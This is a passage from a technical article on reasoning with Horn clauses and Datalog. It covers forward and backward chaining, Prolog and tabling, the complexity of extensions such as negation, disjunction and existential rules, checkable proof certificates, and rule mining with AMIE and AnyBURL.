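An index from atoms to rules lets the program go straight to the rules that mention `a`. Each atom enters `known` only once, so each condition of each rule causes at most one subtraction. The total work is proportional to the total length of the clauses. *Proofs*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, states the same indexing requirement for a simpler version of the procedure.

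Grounding the shared example gives 128 rules with two conditions each, so all the counters start at 2.

| Atom taken from the queue | Counters reduced | Head whose counter reaches 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `lives_in(anna, porto)` | 4 | none |
| `city_of(porto, portugal)` | 4 | `resident_of(anna, portugal)` |
| `official_language(portugal, portuguese)` | 4 | none |
| `resident_of(anna, portugal)` | 4 | `speaks(anna, portuguese)` |
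| `speaks(anna, portuguese)` | 0 | none |

The first atom, `lives_in(anna, porto)`, reduces four counters because it is a condition of R1 for each of the four possible values of C. Three of those four rules also require Porto to be a city of Anna, of Porto or of Portuguese, so their counters stay at 1. The program makes 16 subtractions in total and never touches 114 of the 128 rules after setting their counters.

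The run also produces the proof. Each `reason` entry records the rule that derived an atom, and every condition leaves the queue before its conclusion. If the program numbers the atoms in that order, the result is a proof graph in the ordered format, which a checker can verify.

### What an "or" in the conclusion does to the search

The same procedure handles goal clauses. Garg, in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms*, writes a goal clause as a rule whose conclusion is ⊥, which is always false. If a goal clause's counter reaches zero, the clauses contradict one another. If no goal clause's counter reaches zero, the least model makes every clause true. The procedure therefore decides in linear time whether a set of Horn clauses without variables can all be true together.

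If clauses can have any number of unnegated atoms, the same question is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, and every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

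The four clauses that served as an example of a SAT proof show where the difficulty comes from:

```
x ∨ y       x ∨ ¬y       ¬x ∨ y       ¬x ∨ ¬y
```

Three of them are Horn clauses. `x ∨ ¬y` is the rule `x ← y`, `¬x ∨ y` is the rule `y ← x`, and `¬x ∨ ¬y` is a goal clause. Given only these three, forward chaining has no facts to start from and stops at once. Making both x and y false satisfies all three clauses.

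The clause `x ∨ y` requires at least one of its atoms to be true but doesn't determine which. A solver has to assume one is true, work out the consequences, and try the other if it reaches a contradiction. Each additional such clause can double the number of cases. SAT solvers avoid most of these cases on many practical problems, but not on all. Forward chaining on Horn clauses doesn't need to guess, because it adds an atom only when the atom must be true.

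Deciding whether an atom follows from ground definite clauses is P-complete, as Krötzsch (2016) explains in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time translates into this one, so the clauses can express more than easy problems even though the search is fast. The linear-time search does not guarantee a linear-time solution to all of those problems, because the translation can make the input much longer.

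### Backward chaining

Forward chaining works out which languages everyone in the database speaks, even if the only question is about Anna. Backward chaining starts with the question and looks only at clauses that could help answer it. *Logic Programming* (Apt, 1990) traces the field to an article Kowalski published in 1974. In a memo from the same year, *Logic for Problem Solving*, Kowalski (1974) proposed using logic as a language for reducing problems to subproblems.

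The procedure is SLD resolution. (The letters stand for "selection rule-driven linear resolution for definite clauses".) It keeps a list of subgoals, atoms that still need a proof, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Select a subgoal.
2. Choose a clause whose head can be made equal to it, and give the clause fresh variables.
3. Replace the subgoal with the body of the clause, and apply the values found in step 2 to the whole list.

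Unification makes two atoms equal by giving values to their variables. It resembles the matching that a checker does, except that both the subgoal and the rule can have variables. Abiteboul and his co-authors describe a simple method for atoms without function symbols, which pairs the terms in the same positions and groups terms that have to be equal. If a group contains two different constants, unification fails. Otherwise, each variable takes the constant in its group as its value. If a group has no constant, all its variables become the same variable.

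Unifying the subgoal `resident_of(anna, C1)` with the head `resident_of(X2, C2)` gives two groups of terms that must be equal, {`anna`, X2} and {C1, C2}, so X2 becomes `anna` and C2 becomes C1. Setting both C1 and C2 to `spain` would also make the atoms equal, but the search could then never reach Portugal. SLD resolution therefore uses the most general unifier, which fixes only what is needed to make the atoms equal.

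Here is the run for `speaks(anna, portuguese)`, taking the leftmost subgoal each time:

```
speaks(anna, portuguese)
    R2:  X1 = anna, L1 = portuguese
resident_of(anna,C1), official_language(C1,portuguese)
    R1:  X2 = anna, C2 = C1
lives_in(anna,T2), city_of(T2,C1), official_language(C1,portuguese)
    fact:  T2 = porto
city_of(porto,C1), official_language(C1,portuguese)
    fact:  C1 = portugal
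official_language(portugal, portuguese)
    fact
(empty)
```

This is a proof by contradiction. The opening list stands for the denial "Anna does not speak Portuguese". Each later list follows from the one before it and the clause just used. The last is the empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the denial is false. If the query is `speaks(anna,L)`, the same run binds L to `portuguese` in its last step.

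We get the proof tree by writing the body of each chosen rule under the subgoal it replaced, then filling in the final values. For example, `resident_of(anna,C1)` becomes `resident_of(anna, portugal)`. The five steps give the five nodes of Anna's tree, from top to bottom and left to right.

Gallier's *SLD-Resolution and Logic Programming* also gives a procedure for the reverse conversion, which flattens a tree-shaped proof into such a sequence of goals. Every atom that follows has a proof tree, so it also has a successful run. Poole and Mackworth use this correspondence to show that backward chaining is sound and complete. Apt and van Emden, in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, describe the successful runs directly in terms of the least fixpoint.

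The choice of subgoal does not affect whether a proof exists, because every subgoal must be proved, but it can greatly affect how long the search takes. After R1 in the run above, selecting `city_of(T2,C1)` would mean going through every city in the database, while selecting `lives_in(anna,T2)` leaves only Anna's town. Poole and Mackworth recommend selecting the subgoal most likely to fail. The choice of clause is different because a wrong clause may not lead to a proof, and the program then has to try another.

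### Prolog, loops and tabling

Prolog searches for a proof depth-first, with backtracking. It always takes the leftmost subgoal and tries the clauses in the order the programmer wrote them. It follows each attempt as far as it goes, then returns to the most recent choice with an untried alternative.

Suppose Anna also has a home in Geneva, and `lives_in(anna, geneva)` comes before `lives_in(anna, porto)` in the database. Prolog sets T2 to `geneva` and C1 to `switzerland`, and then finds no fact `official_language(switzerland, portuguese)`. It goes back, tries `porto`, and succeeds. Geneva does not appear in the resulting proof tree.

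Depth-first search can also go on for ever. Consider these two clauses, in this order:

```
married(X,Y) ← married(Y,X)
married(bob, sara)
```

The query `married(sara, bob)` leads to `married(bob, sara)`, then back to `married(sara, bob)`. Prolog tries the rule first every time and never gets to the fact. Writing the fact first solves the problem for this query but not for `married(sara, anna)`, which has no proof. Prolog keeps swapping the names in that query forever, whether the rule or the fact comes first. Forward chaining adds `married(sara, bob)`, has nothing more to add, and stops.

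In *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, Kowalski separates what the clauses mean from how a program searches them, and argues that changing the search affects only efficiency. The search doesn't change which atoms follow from the clauses, but the order of two clauses can determine whether Prolog ever returns an answer.

Stopping whenever a list of goals repeats would handle the marriage rule, but not every rule. With `trans(X,Z) ← trans(X,Y), edge(Y,Z)`, the query `trans(a,Z)` becomes `trans(a,Y1), edge(Y1,Z)`, then `trans(a,Y2), edge(Y2,Y1), edge(Y1,Z)`. The lists keep growing, so none repeats an earlier one.

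Tabling solves both problems. The program stores each subgoal it meets in a table, along with the answers found for it. When the same subgoal comes up again, possibly with different variable names, the program takes answers from the table instead of expanding the subgoal again. If more answers arrive later, it uses those too.

To prove `married(sara, anna)`, the search adds that subgoal to the table and then adds `married(anna, sara)`. Expanding the second subgoal leads back to the first, which is already in the table and has no answers. Nothing is left to try, so both subgoals fail and the search ends. A tabled search always ends in Datalog because there are only finitely many different subgoals and answers.

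Tabling also removes repeated work, because a table stores each different atom only once. By contrast, each step of a successful SLD run corresponds to one node of a proof tree, so the doubling example on a chain of 20 edges takes more than three million steps.

Datalog engines often get the benefit of backward chaining by rewriting the rules and then chaining forwards. Magic sets are the standard technique. In the simplest case, the rewriting adds a condition to R1 that restricts it to the people in the question:

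```
wanted(anna)
resident_of(X,C) ← wanted(X), lives_in(X,T), city_of(T,C)
```

Forward chaining with this rule works out Anna's country and ignores everyone else's.

### What variables cost

The linear-time result applies to clauses without variables, and replacing variables with constants can greatly increase the number of clauses. If there are N constants, a rule with m variables has N^m ground instances. R1 has 4³ = 64 instances in the example, but would have 10^18 in a database with a million constants. Practical engines therefore look up stored atoms that together match a rule's conditions instead of listing every ground instance. Semi-naive evaluation limits each round to matches that use at least one atom added in the previous round.

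The worst-case cost depends on what is allowed to vary. If the rules stay the same and only the data grows, m is fixed, N^m is a polynomial, and the whole computation takes polynomial time. Krötzsch shows that this case is also P-complete, using a Datalog program with two rules:

```
true(X) ← given(X)
true(X) ← rule(X,Y,Z), true(Y), true(Z)
```

The program treats other clauses as data. If a1 to a5 name the five atoms in Anna's proof, with the three facts first, the data is `given(a1)`, `given(a2)`, `given(a3)`, `rule(a4,a1,a2)` and `rule(a5,a4,a3)`. The program then derives `true(a5)`. Any set of ground rules with two conditions each can go into the database this way, and that restricted form is already P-complete.

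If the rules can vary as well, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The time can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A few short rules can already count in binary:

```
count(0,0,0)
count(X,Y,1) ← count(X,Y,0)
count(X,1,0) ← count(X,0,1)
count(1,0,0) ← count(0,1,1)
```

These clauses derive eight atoms, `count(0,0,1)`, `count(0,1,0)` and so on up to `count(1,1,1)`. If `count` had 30 positions, 30 rules and one fact would derive more than a billion atoms. Krötzsch's proof uses a binary counter to number the steps and memory cells of a Turing machine, which can then run for exponentially many steps. The proof depends on relations with many positions. In a knowledge graph, every relation has two positions, so each can hold at most N² atoms.

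A single rule can be hard to apply even then, if its body is long. Suppose the facts list the six ordered pairs of different colours among red, green and blue, such as `differ(red, green)`. The following rule asks whether three colours are enough for a map of Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg if neighbours must differ:

```
colourable ← differ(B,F), differ(B,G), differ(B,L),
             differ(F,G), differ(F,L), differ(G,L)
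```

A match for the body is a colouring of the map with three colours, and none exists because all four countries border one another. Any other map gives a similar rule, with one variable for each country and one condition for each border. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours is NP-complete, so matching a body against the facts is NP-complete in the length of the body. This difficulty does not arise for R1 and R2, because their bodies have only two conditions each.

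With function symbols the problem is undecidable, but if the atom follows, it appears at some finite stage, and a program that builds the stages in order will reach it. Otherwise, the program may run forever. Depth-first search can fail even when a proof exists, because it may go down an infinite branch before reaching the proof.

### Which of these costs a checker avoids

| Clauses | Finding out whether an atom follows | Size of the proof to check |
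| --- | --- | --- |
| no variables | linear time | at most one node per atom, as a graph |
| Datalog, fixed rules | polynomial time | polynomial in the data |
| Datalog, any rules | exponential time | can be exponential in the rules |
| one rule with a long body | NP-complete | one node and its children |
| with function symbols | undecidable | finite, but with no computable limit |

In all of these cases, a checker avoids choosing clauses, hitting dead ends and following infinite branches, as well as the work of matching a long body. A proof that some map is colourable has atoms such as `differ(red, green)` as its leaves, so the checker reads the colours from the leaves and compares them with the rule in one pass. This works because the children are in the same order as the conditions. If they could come in any order, the checker would have to match each child to its condition, which could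 require a search.

The checker still has to read the whole proof. In the counting example with 30 positions, the proof of the last atom includes every earlier atom. It has over a billion nodes, all different, so storing it as a graph doesn't make it smaller. With function symbols, no program can calculate in advance how large a proof might have to be. If one could, it could decide whether an atom follows by trying every tree up to that size, and no program can decide that in general.

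A proof tree also cannot confirm that an atom does not follow. The natural certificate for that is a model that leaves the atom out. For example, the five-atom least model shows that `speaks(anna, english)` does not follow. To accept this model, a checker has to confirm that the five atoms include all the facts and that no ground rule has its whole body among them and its head outside. The checker therefore has to search for matches again, which for a rule with a long body is as hard as showing that a map has no colouring.

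## Which reasoning does not fit this form, and what does adding it cost?

Definite clauses cannot express "the fault is in the pump or the valve", "the shop is open unless it is a holiday", "every person has a mother" or "nobody is born in two places", but there is an extension of the language for each. Allowing statements like the first two can make the search as hard as SAT or harder, and allowing statements like the third can make it run forever. The fourth kind adds almost no computation, because forward chaining already handles it.

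### Alternatives

Suppose a cooling system has one broken part, and either possible fault makes it overheat:

```
faulty(pump) ∨ faulty(valve)
overheats ← faulty(pump)
overheats ← faulty(valve)
```

`overheats` follows because it is true whichever part is faulty. There are two minimal models (models with no smaller model inside them) instead of a single least model. One contains `faulty(pump)` and `overheats`, and the other contains `faulty(valve)` and `overheats`. An atom follows exactly when it is in every minimal model, so neither fault follows on its own.

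An ordinary proof tree cannot have `overheats` at its root, because neither rule's condition is derivable. The proof has to go by cases, with one tree assuming a faulty pump and another assuming a faulty valve. A checker must confirm that the cases cover all the alternatives, that both trees have the same root, and that each tree uses only its own assumption. If a tree could use both assumptions, it could prove conclusions that hold only when both parts are faulty.

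Each of these checks is easy, but every further alternative can double the number of cases. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) describes a form of forward chaining that shows this growth. When a rule has "or" in its conclusion, the procedure makes one copy of the current set of facts for each alternative, so the run becomes a tree of fact sets instead of a single growing set.

Deciding whether an atom follows is now as hard as showing that a SAT problem has no solution. A SAT solver's proof can be very long even if the solver skips most of the cases. Philipp tested a verified LRAT checker on 206 such proofs, the largest of which was 4.6 GB. On the larger proofs, the checker was about as fast as the best unverified checker when it used one thread, and faster when it used eight. Checking is therefore still practical, though it can mean reading gigabytes of proof.

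### Negated conditions

```
weekday(monday)
open(D) ← weekday(D), not holiday(D)
```

If "not" has its ordinary logical meaning, the rule only means that every weekday is a holiday or a day when the shop is open. Before the program could conclude that the shop is open on Monday, someone would have to state that Monday is not a holiday, and each other working day would need its own statement. Negation as failure removes the need for these statements by applying the closed-world assumption inside the rule. The program tries to prove `holiday(monday)`, and if the proof fails, it treats `not holiday(monday)` as true.

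Reasoning with definite clauses is monotonic: adding clauses never removes a conclusion, so a proof tree remains valid when facts are added later. Negation as failure is not monotonic. If a rule concludes `open(monday)` because `holiday(monday)` cannot be proved, adding the fact `holiday(monday)` removes that conclusion. A certificate for `open(monday)` is therefore valid only for the exact set of facts it was made from.

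The meaning of a program with "not" is also less obvious, and *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) surveys a range of proposals for defining it. The easy case is a stratified program, whose relations fall into layers so that a rule negates only relations from layers below its head. Here `holiday` is in the lower layer and `open` in the upper one. The evaluator finishes each layer before starting the next, so it has the full list of holidays before it evaluates `not holiday(D)`. With fixed rules, this still takes polynomial time and gives only one result.

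Some programs have no such layers:

```
on_duty(anna) ← not on_duty(bruno)
on_duty(bruno) ← not on_duty(anna)
```

Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a definition in 1988 that covers these too. To test a guessed set S of atoms, we delete every rule that has a condition `not A` with A in S, then delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The result is a set of definite clauses, which has a least model. If that model is S, then S is a stable model of the original program.

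If S is {`on_duty(anna)`}, the second rule disappears and the first becomes the fact `on_duty(anna)`. The least model is then S, so S is stable. The set {`on_duty(bruno)`} is stable for the same reason. The set containing both atoms is not stable, because both rules disappear and the least model is empty. The empty set isn't stable either, because both rules become facts and the least model contains both atoms. The single rule `on_duty(anna) ← not on_duty(anna)` has no stable model.

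In answer set programming, people write a problem as rules whose stable models, also called answer sets, are the solutions. A duty roster problem with two answer sets has two possible assignments. The computational complexity depends on which features the rules use. The table is for rules without variables.

| Rules | Does a stable model exist? | Checking a proposed one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| definite, or stratified "not" | always exactly one | polynomial time |
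| any use of "not" | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| any use of "not", and "or" in heads | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The NP-completeness result is in *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008), and Eiter and Gottlob proved the Σ₂ᵖ result for programs that also have "or". Σ₂ᵖ is the level above NP, with problems of the form "is there a candidate that passes a test?", where the test can be as hard as showing that a SAT problem has no solution. The last column of the table gives the complexity of that test, taken from *Complexity of Model Checking and Bounded Predicate Arities* by Eiter, Faber and colleagues.

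Negation also makes certificates harder to produce. A tree for `open(monday)` needs a leaf for `not holiday(monday)`, and the checker needs evidence that `holiday(monday)` has no proof. Tantow and colleagues note that proving this would require referring to all facts of a certain shape, which makes the proof longer. Researchers have verified whole engines for stratified Datalog, but Tantow and colleagues knew of no certificate checker for that language.

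In answer set programming, the claims that need a certificate are "there is no answer set" and "this answer set is the best one". *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019) introduced a proof format for the first claim. A solver first translates the rules into clauses that require, among other things, a supporting rule for every true atom. These clauses still allow circular support, as in the marriage of Anna and Bruno. Stable models exclude such circles, so the proof needs extra steps to rule them out.

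Philipp's AI agents modified clingo, a widely used answer set solver, to output certificates with these steps. In 15,693 runs on benchmark programs, two verified checkers accepted 15,662 certificates, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. The certificates do not cover grounding, so users must still trust clingo to do that step correctly.

### Individuals without names

"Every person has a mother, who is also a person" is an existential rule:

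```
∃Y ( mother(X,Y) ∧ person(Y) ) ← person(X)
```

Database researchers call forward chaining with such rules the chase. If there is no suitable Y among the known facts, the chase creates a placeholder called a null. From `person(anna)` it derives `mother(anna,n1)` and `person(n1)`. Because n1 is a person, the chase must add a mother n2, then a mother n3 for n2, and so on without end. Writing `mother(anna)` in place of n1 gives a program with function symbols. *Restricted Chase Termination for Existential Rules* (2020) notes that the result is a set of Horn clauses, so this extension adds nothing beyond what function symbols can already do.

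Other existential rules do no harm. The converse of R1 is an example:

```
∃T ( lives_in(X,T) ∧ city_of(T,C) ) ← resident_of(X,C)
```

Anna is a resident of Portugal, and the facts already include that she lives in Porto, a Portuguese city. The restricted chase checks for such a city before creating one, so it adds nothing and stops. The Skolem chase skips this check and adds a second, unnamed city for Anna, which may or may not be Porto, before it also stops.

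No program can always tell in advance whether the chase will end, even for a single database, as *Chase Termination Beyond Polynomial Time* (2024) notes. Whether an atom follows is also undecidable unless the rules obey some restriction. *Taming the Infinite Chase* (Calì, Gottlob and Kifer, 2012) studies guarded rules, in which one condition contains all the variables of the body. The chase may still be infinite, but its result is close enough to a tree in shape that a program can always answer questions about it. With fixed guarded rules, answering a question about a single atom takes polynomial time. If the rules can vary, the problem is complete for double exponential time.

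Calì and colleagues give a fixed set of guarded rules that becomes undecidable when one unguarded rule is added. R1 is unguarded, because neither of its conditions contains all of X, T and C. They also allow weakly guarded rules, where the guard has to cover only the variables that could stand for a null. R1 and the rule about mothers are weakly guarded when taken together, since no rule invents a place or makes an invented person live anywhere. Answering questions with weakly guarded rules can take exponential time, even when the rules are fixed.

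Existential rules complicate checking a proof much less than searching for one. If an atom follows, it appears after finitely many steps of the chase, and those steps form a finite proof. Tantow and colleagues count existential rules among the extensions closest to their checker because the proofs have a similar structure. Gerlach has since written about 19,000 lines of Lean on the theory of the chase, partly because intuition in this area has proved unreliable. For example, a published result implied that, for one version of the termination problem, a program could at least confirm termination whenever it occurs. Other researchers later proved that version to be far harder.

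### Prohibitions

Suppose a database lists Anna as born in Porto and also in Faro, and one entry is a typing error. Definite clauses cannot contradict one another, so an engine will draw conclusions from both entries, a checker will accept the proof trees, and nothing in the output will reveal the error.

A prohibition does:

```
false ← born_in(X,P), born_in(X,Q), different(P,Q)
```

The rule that no one has two different birthplaces is a goal clause, so it is Horn but not definite. Databases and textbooks call it an integrity constraint. If forward chaining derives `false`, the contradiction has a normal proof tree with the two birthplaces among its leaves, and the same checker can verify it. Prohibitions also allow proofs of negative statements. If the only entry for Anna's birthplace is Porto, and Porto and Faro are different, the clauses imply that Anna was not born in Faro.

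A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which part. *Proving by Contradiction*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, uses contradictions to find faults. In its house wiring example, the rules describe how the lights behave if every component works. All the switches are up and two lights are dark, which contradicts the rules in two ways. One contradiction depends on a circuit breaker, two switches and a light, and the other on the same circuit breaker, a third switch and the other light. At least one component from each group must be faulty, so either the circuit breaker has failed or one of six pairs of other components has. The possibilities multiply with each further contradiction that involves different components, so ten contradictions that each depend on three components, with none shared, would leave 3^10 = 59,049 combinations.

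Prohibitions catch only the errors that somebody thought to prohibit. If Anna has left Porto and the database has no newer address, the outdated `lives_in(anna, porto)` contradicts nothing. A prohibition can also be too strict. `born_in(anna, porto)` and `born_in(anna, portugal)` can both be true, but the rule above rejects them if the database lists Porto and Portugal as different.

### Certifying that something does not follow

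To prove that an atom does not follow, one can present any model in which it is false, not only the least model. Tantow and colleagues include a model check in their Lean program, mainly to find out whether an engine has missed any conclusions. The check collects all the atoms from the submitted proofs into a set and tests whether that set satisfies the rules.

The test matches each rule's first condition against the atoms in the set. For every match, it fills in the values throughout the rule and goes on to the next condition. If a condition has no match, the test abandons that attempt. If all the conditions match, the head must be in the set. For the five atoms about Anna, R1 has one complete match, through Porto, and its head `resident_of(anna, portugal)` is in the set. R2 also has one, and its head `speaks(anna, portuguese)` is in the set. The set passes, which confirms that `speaks(anna,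 english)` does not follow.

Tantow and colleagues proved in Lean that the test gives the right result, provided that every variable in the head of a rule also occurs in its body. They describe the prototype as a first version without the optimisations needed for large models. It does not read a database, so it cannot detect when a stored fact is missing from the set. For instance, the empty set satisfies both R1 and R2, so someone has to check separately that the set contains every stored fact.

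The same approach works outside Datalog. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems, some of which have the answer "neutral", meaning that the premises don't settle the question either way. The generator supplies small countermodels for these, and an independent checker evaluates them without calling a solver. In a test of 540 certificates of various kinds from nine logics, the checker accepted all of them and caught every deliberate change that made a certificate invalid.

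With existential rules, there may be no finite model to present. Add these two rules to the one about mothers:

```
ancestor(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
ancestor(X,Z) ← ancestor(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
```

It does not follow that someone is their own ancestor, because the endless chain n1, n2, n3 and so on is a model in which nobody is. In a finite model, however, the line of mothers must return to someone already in it, and that person is her own ancestor. Every countermodel is therefore infinite, and a certificate would have to describe it in some finite way. *Decidability of Querying First-Order Theories via Countermodels of Finite Width* (2023) identifies sets of rules for which it is enough to consider countermodels with a simple structure, even if they are infinite.

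### Disproofs from negative facts

Tarau (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass, and what Horn Clause Programs Found There*, proposes another way to show that something is false. A dual Horn clause has at most one negated atom, whereas a Horn clause has at most one unnegated atom. Written as an implication, it has one condition and a list of alternatives as its conclusion:

```
faulty(pump) → low(pressure) ∨ on(alarm)
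```

Suppose that if a pump is faulty, the pressure is low or the alarm is on. If an engineer records that the pressure is not low and the alarm is not on, the pump is not faulty. To disprove an atom, the program disproves all the alternatives that would follow from it, continuing until it reaches explicit negative facts. This is backward chaining with the signs reversed. Writing `pump_ok` for "the pump is not faulty", `pressure_ok` for "the pressure is not low" and `alarm_off` for "the alarm is not on" turns the rule into the definite Horn clause `pump_ok ← pressure_ok, alarm_off`. Disproofs are therefore proof trees that an ordinary checker can verify, and without variables the search takes polynomial time.

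Tarau illustrates the difference from negation as failure with two suspects. Proof of guilt would require DNA or fingerprints. Investigators recorded that they found neither for Alice, but recorded nothing about Bob. The program exonerates Alice and keeps Bob under investigation. Negation as failure would treat them alike, because neither can be proved guilty.

Someone has to supply the negative facts, and there is no end of them. Tarau raises this objection himself, noting that the things that are not white swans include galaxies. He answers that many decisions depend on only a few positive and negative facts, which people can list.

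Tarau keeps Horn clauses and dual Horn clauses in separate modules. This is necessary for speed, because deciding whether a set containing both kinds of clause about the same atoms can be true together is NP-complete. But a program can then prove an atom in one module and disprove it in the other, and the contradiction goes undetected unless someone adds a prohibition that covers both modules.

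## How are rules of this form mined from data?

People can write rules like R1 and R2 by hand, but a large knowledge graph has hundreds of relations, which is too many to try every combination by hand. A rule miner is a program that searches a graph for rules that hold often enough to be useful. Most of the rules it finds have exceptions, so it gives each rule a score. Two widely used miners are AMIE, which lists every rule above chosen thresholds, and AnyBURL, which samples the graph to find many good rules quickly but may miss some.

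### How the form keeps the search manageable

The simplest bodies are paths. The body of R2 is a two-step path from a person to a country to a language. With N relations, each usable in either direction, there are (2N)^k paths of k steps (Wang and Li, 2015, *RDF2Rules*). FB15k-237, a test graph taken from the knowledge graph Freebase, has 237 relations, so it allows 474³, or about 106 million, three-step bodies for each head. Any relation can be the head, so there are about 25 billion possible rules with three-step bodies.

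A definite clause has a single head, so a miner can test each rule alone. It finds the values that satisfy the body, puts them into the head, and looks up the resulting atom in the graph. A rule that concluded "speaks Dutch or French" would give no single atom to look up. Miners also apply each rule only once, to the recorded facts, and don't chain it with other rules. A rule's score therefore doesn't depend on what else the miner has found, and many processors can score rules at the same time.

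The body of a rule is a database query. For R2, the query `resident_of(X,C), official_language(C,L)` returns pairs of a person and a language, and each pair is a prediction. The miner can answer the query using the same indexes as any database program.

The largest saving comes from the way conditions combine. Suppose we add a condition to R2:

```
speaks(X,L) ← resident_of(X,C), official_language(C,L), born_in(X,C)
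```

R2 predicts everything this rule predicts. Adding a condition therefore can't increase the number of correct predictions. If a rule has too few correct predictions, so does every rule that adds conditions to it, and the miner can skip them all. In FB15k-237, rejecting a single first step removes 474², or 224,676, three-step bodies for that head.

This works only if the miner counts predictions rather than the ways of reaching them. In Wang and Li's example, a path leads from a person to their spouse and then to the spouse's children. A couple with three children provides one instance of the first step but three of the whole path, so the count grows as the path gets longer. Wang and Li avoid this by counting the distinct entities at each position in the path and taking the smallest count.

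### Support and confidence

The support of a rule is the number of its predictions that are in the data. Head coverage is the support divided by the number of recorded facts with the head's relation. Confidence is the share of a rule's predictions that are correct. A knowledge graph does not record which statements are false, so each mining method needs a way to choose which predictions to count as wrong.

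Suppose R2 makes 10 predictions about 10 people in a graph that has 24 `speaks` facts:

| What the graph contains | People |
| --- | --- |
| the predicted language | 6 |
| only another language | 1 |
| no language | 3 |

The support is 6 and the head coverage is 6/24, or 25%. Standard confidence uses the closed-world assumption, which counts every unrecorded prediction as wrong, and gives 6/10 = 0.60. This penalises a rule for predicting anything new, although finding new facts is usually the reason for mining rules.

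In *AMIE*, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues introduced a compromise called the partial completeness assumption (PCA). It assumes that if the graph lists at least one language for a person, it lists all of them. If it lists none, that person's languages are treated as unknown. The person listed with only a different language is therefore a counterexample, and the three people with no listed language are excluded from the calculation. The PCA confidence is 6/7, or 0.86.

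The calculation depends on which end of the relation the program holds fixed. AMIE 3 fixes the end whose entities have fewer values on average at the other end (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020, *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3*). For `speaks`, it checks whether the person has any recorded language. For a relation from mothers to children, it would check whether the child has any recorded mother, because a child has only one mother but a mother can have several children.

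If the recorded facts are true, standard confidence is a lower bound on the share of correct predictions. In the example, the true share lies between 0.60 and 1, depending on how many of the four unrecorded predictions are correct. PCA confidence estimates this share and can be too high or too low.

Adding a condition to a rule can raise its confidence but never its support. If five of the ten people were born in the country where they live, and the graph lists the predicted language for all five, adding `born_in(X,C)` lowers the support from 6 to 5 but raises both kinds of confidence to 1. A miner therefore can't discard a branch of the search just because its first rule has low confidence.

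### AMIE 3 searches from general to specific

AMIE starts with rules that have no conditions and adds conditions one at a time. It can reach R2 in two steps:

```
speaks(X,L) ←
speaks(X,L) ← official_language(C,L)
speaks(X,L) ← official_language(C,L), resident_of(X,C)
```

The middle rule isn't usable, because X is in its head but not in its body. AMIE keeps it as an intermediate step toward other rules, but outputs only closed rules, in which every variable occurs in at least two atoms.

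*Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to add a condition to a rule. A dangling atom introduces a new variable, such as C in `official_language(C,L)`. A closing atom, such as `resident_of(X,C)`, uses only variables already in the rule. An instantiated atom contains a constant, such as `portugal` in `resident_of(X, portugal)`. AMIE uses instantiated atoms only if the user asks for them, because they greatly enlarge the search. On YAGO2, a graph of about 948,000 facts, the original version took 3.6 minutes without constants and 17.8 minutes with them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' results page for *AMIE*.

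The current version, AMIE 3, repeats these steps until its queue of rules is empty:

1. Take the next rule from the queue.
2. Output the rule if it is closed, its PCA confidence is above 0.1, and it has a higher confidence than every rule already found with the same head and only some of its conditions.
3. If the rule has fewer than three atoms, including the head, and its confidence can still improve, form every rule that adds one atom to it.
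4. Put the new rules in the queue, leaving out duplicates and any with a head coverage below 1%.

The numbers are default settings that the user can change. They matter for Anna, whose graph might have no `resident_of` facts at all. AMIE could not then learn R1 or R2, and would need a single rule that does the work of both:

```
speaks(X,L) ← lives_in(X,T), city_of(T,C), official_language(C,L)
```

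This rule has four atoms, so AMIE finds it only if the user raises the limit.

Much of the running time goes into calculating confidence, and bad rules take longest because they make the most predictions. AMIE 3 stops counting once a rule is certain to fall below the minimum confidence. If a rule has a support of 6 and the minimum confidence is 0.1, AMIE 3 can stop as soon as the denominator passes 60, even if the full count would run into millions. Lajus and colleagues found that this made the run up to four times faster.

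The order of counting matters even more for some rules. A body that contains `has_gender(X,G), has_gender(Y,G)` pairs each person with everyone of the same gender. AMIE 3 starts counting from whichever variable the known head fact already restricts. On the YAGO2s graph, every count took less than 10 seconds. Some would have taken hours, and one would have taken days, if AMIE 3 had started from the other variable.

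AMIE 3 calculates exact scores and finds every rule that meets its thresholds. Lajus and colleagues compared it with RuDiK, which looks for a smaller set of rules good enough to cover the known facts. On Wikidata, RuDiK ran for 23 hours and couldn't process the 22 largest relations, which hold 84% of the facts, because its database queries timed out. In less time, AMIE 3 found 1,703 rules that use those relations. One of them derives a place's country from its region and has a support of over 7 million. However, AMIE 3 needs a lot of memory, and this run used nearly all of the machine's 500 GB.

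### AnyBURL generalises from sampled paths

AnyBURL works from particular facts to general rules. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt describe it in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* as a loop that runs for as long as the user allows. Suppose the graph contains `speaks(anna, portuguese)` and the three facts about where she lives.

The program samples a path. Starting from the `speaks` fact, it walks at random from Anna to Porto and from Porto to Portugal. Random walks rarely return to where they started, so for the last step the program looks for an edge that closes the loop, and finds the one from Portugal to Portuguese. The path becomes a ground rule:

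```
speaks(anna, portuguese) ← lives_in(anna, porto), city_of(porto, portugal),
                           official_language(portugal, portuguese)
```

This rule predicts only a fact that is already in the graph. Replacing each constant with a variable gives the four-atom rule above. AnyBURL can also keep a constant in the head. From a path that doesn't close, such as the `speaks` fact followed by `lives_in(anna, porto)`, it makes two rules:

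```
speaks(X, portuguese) ← lives_in(X, porto)
speaks(X, portuguese) ← lives_in(X,T)
```

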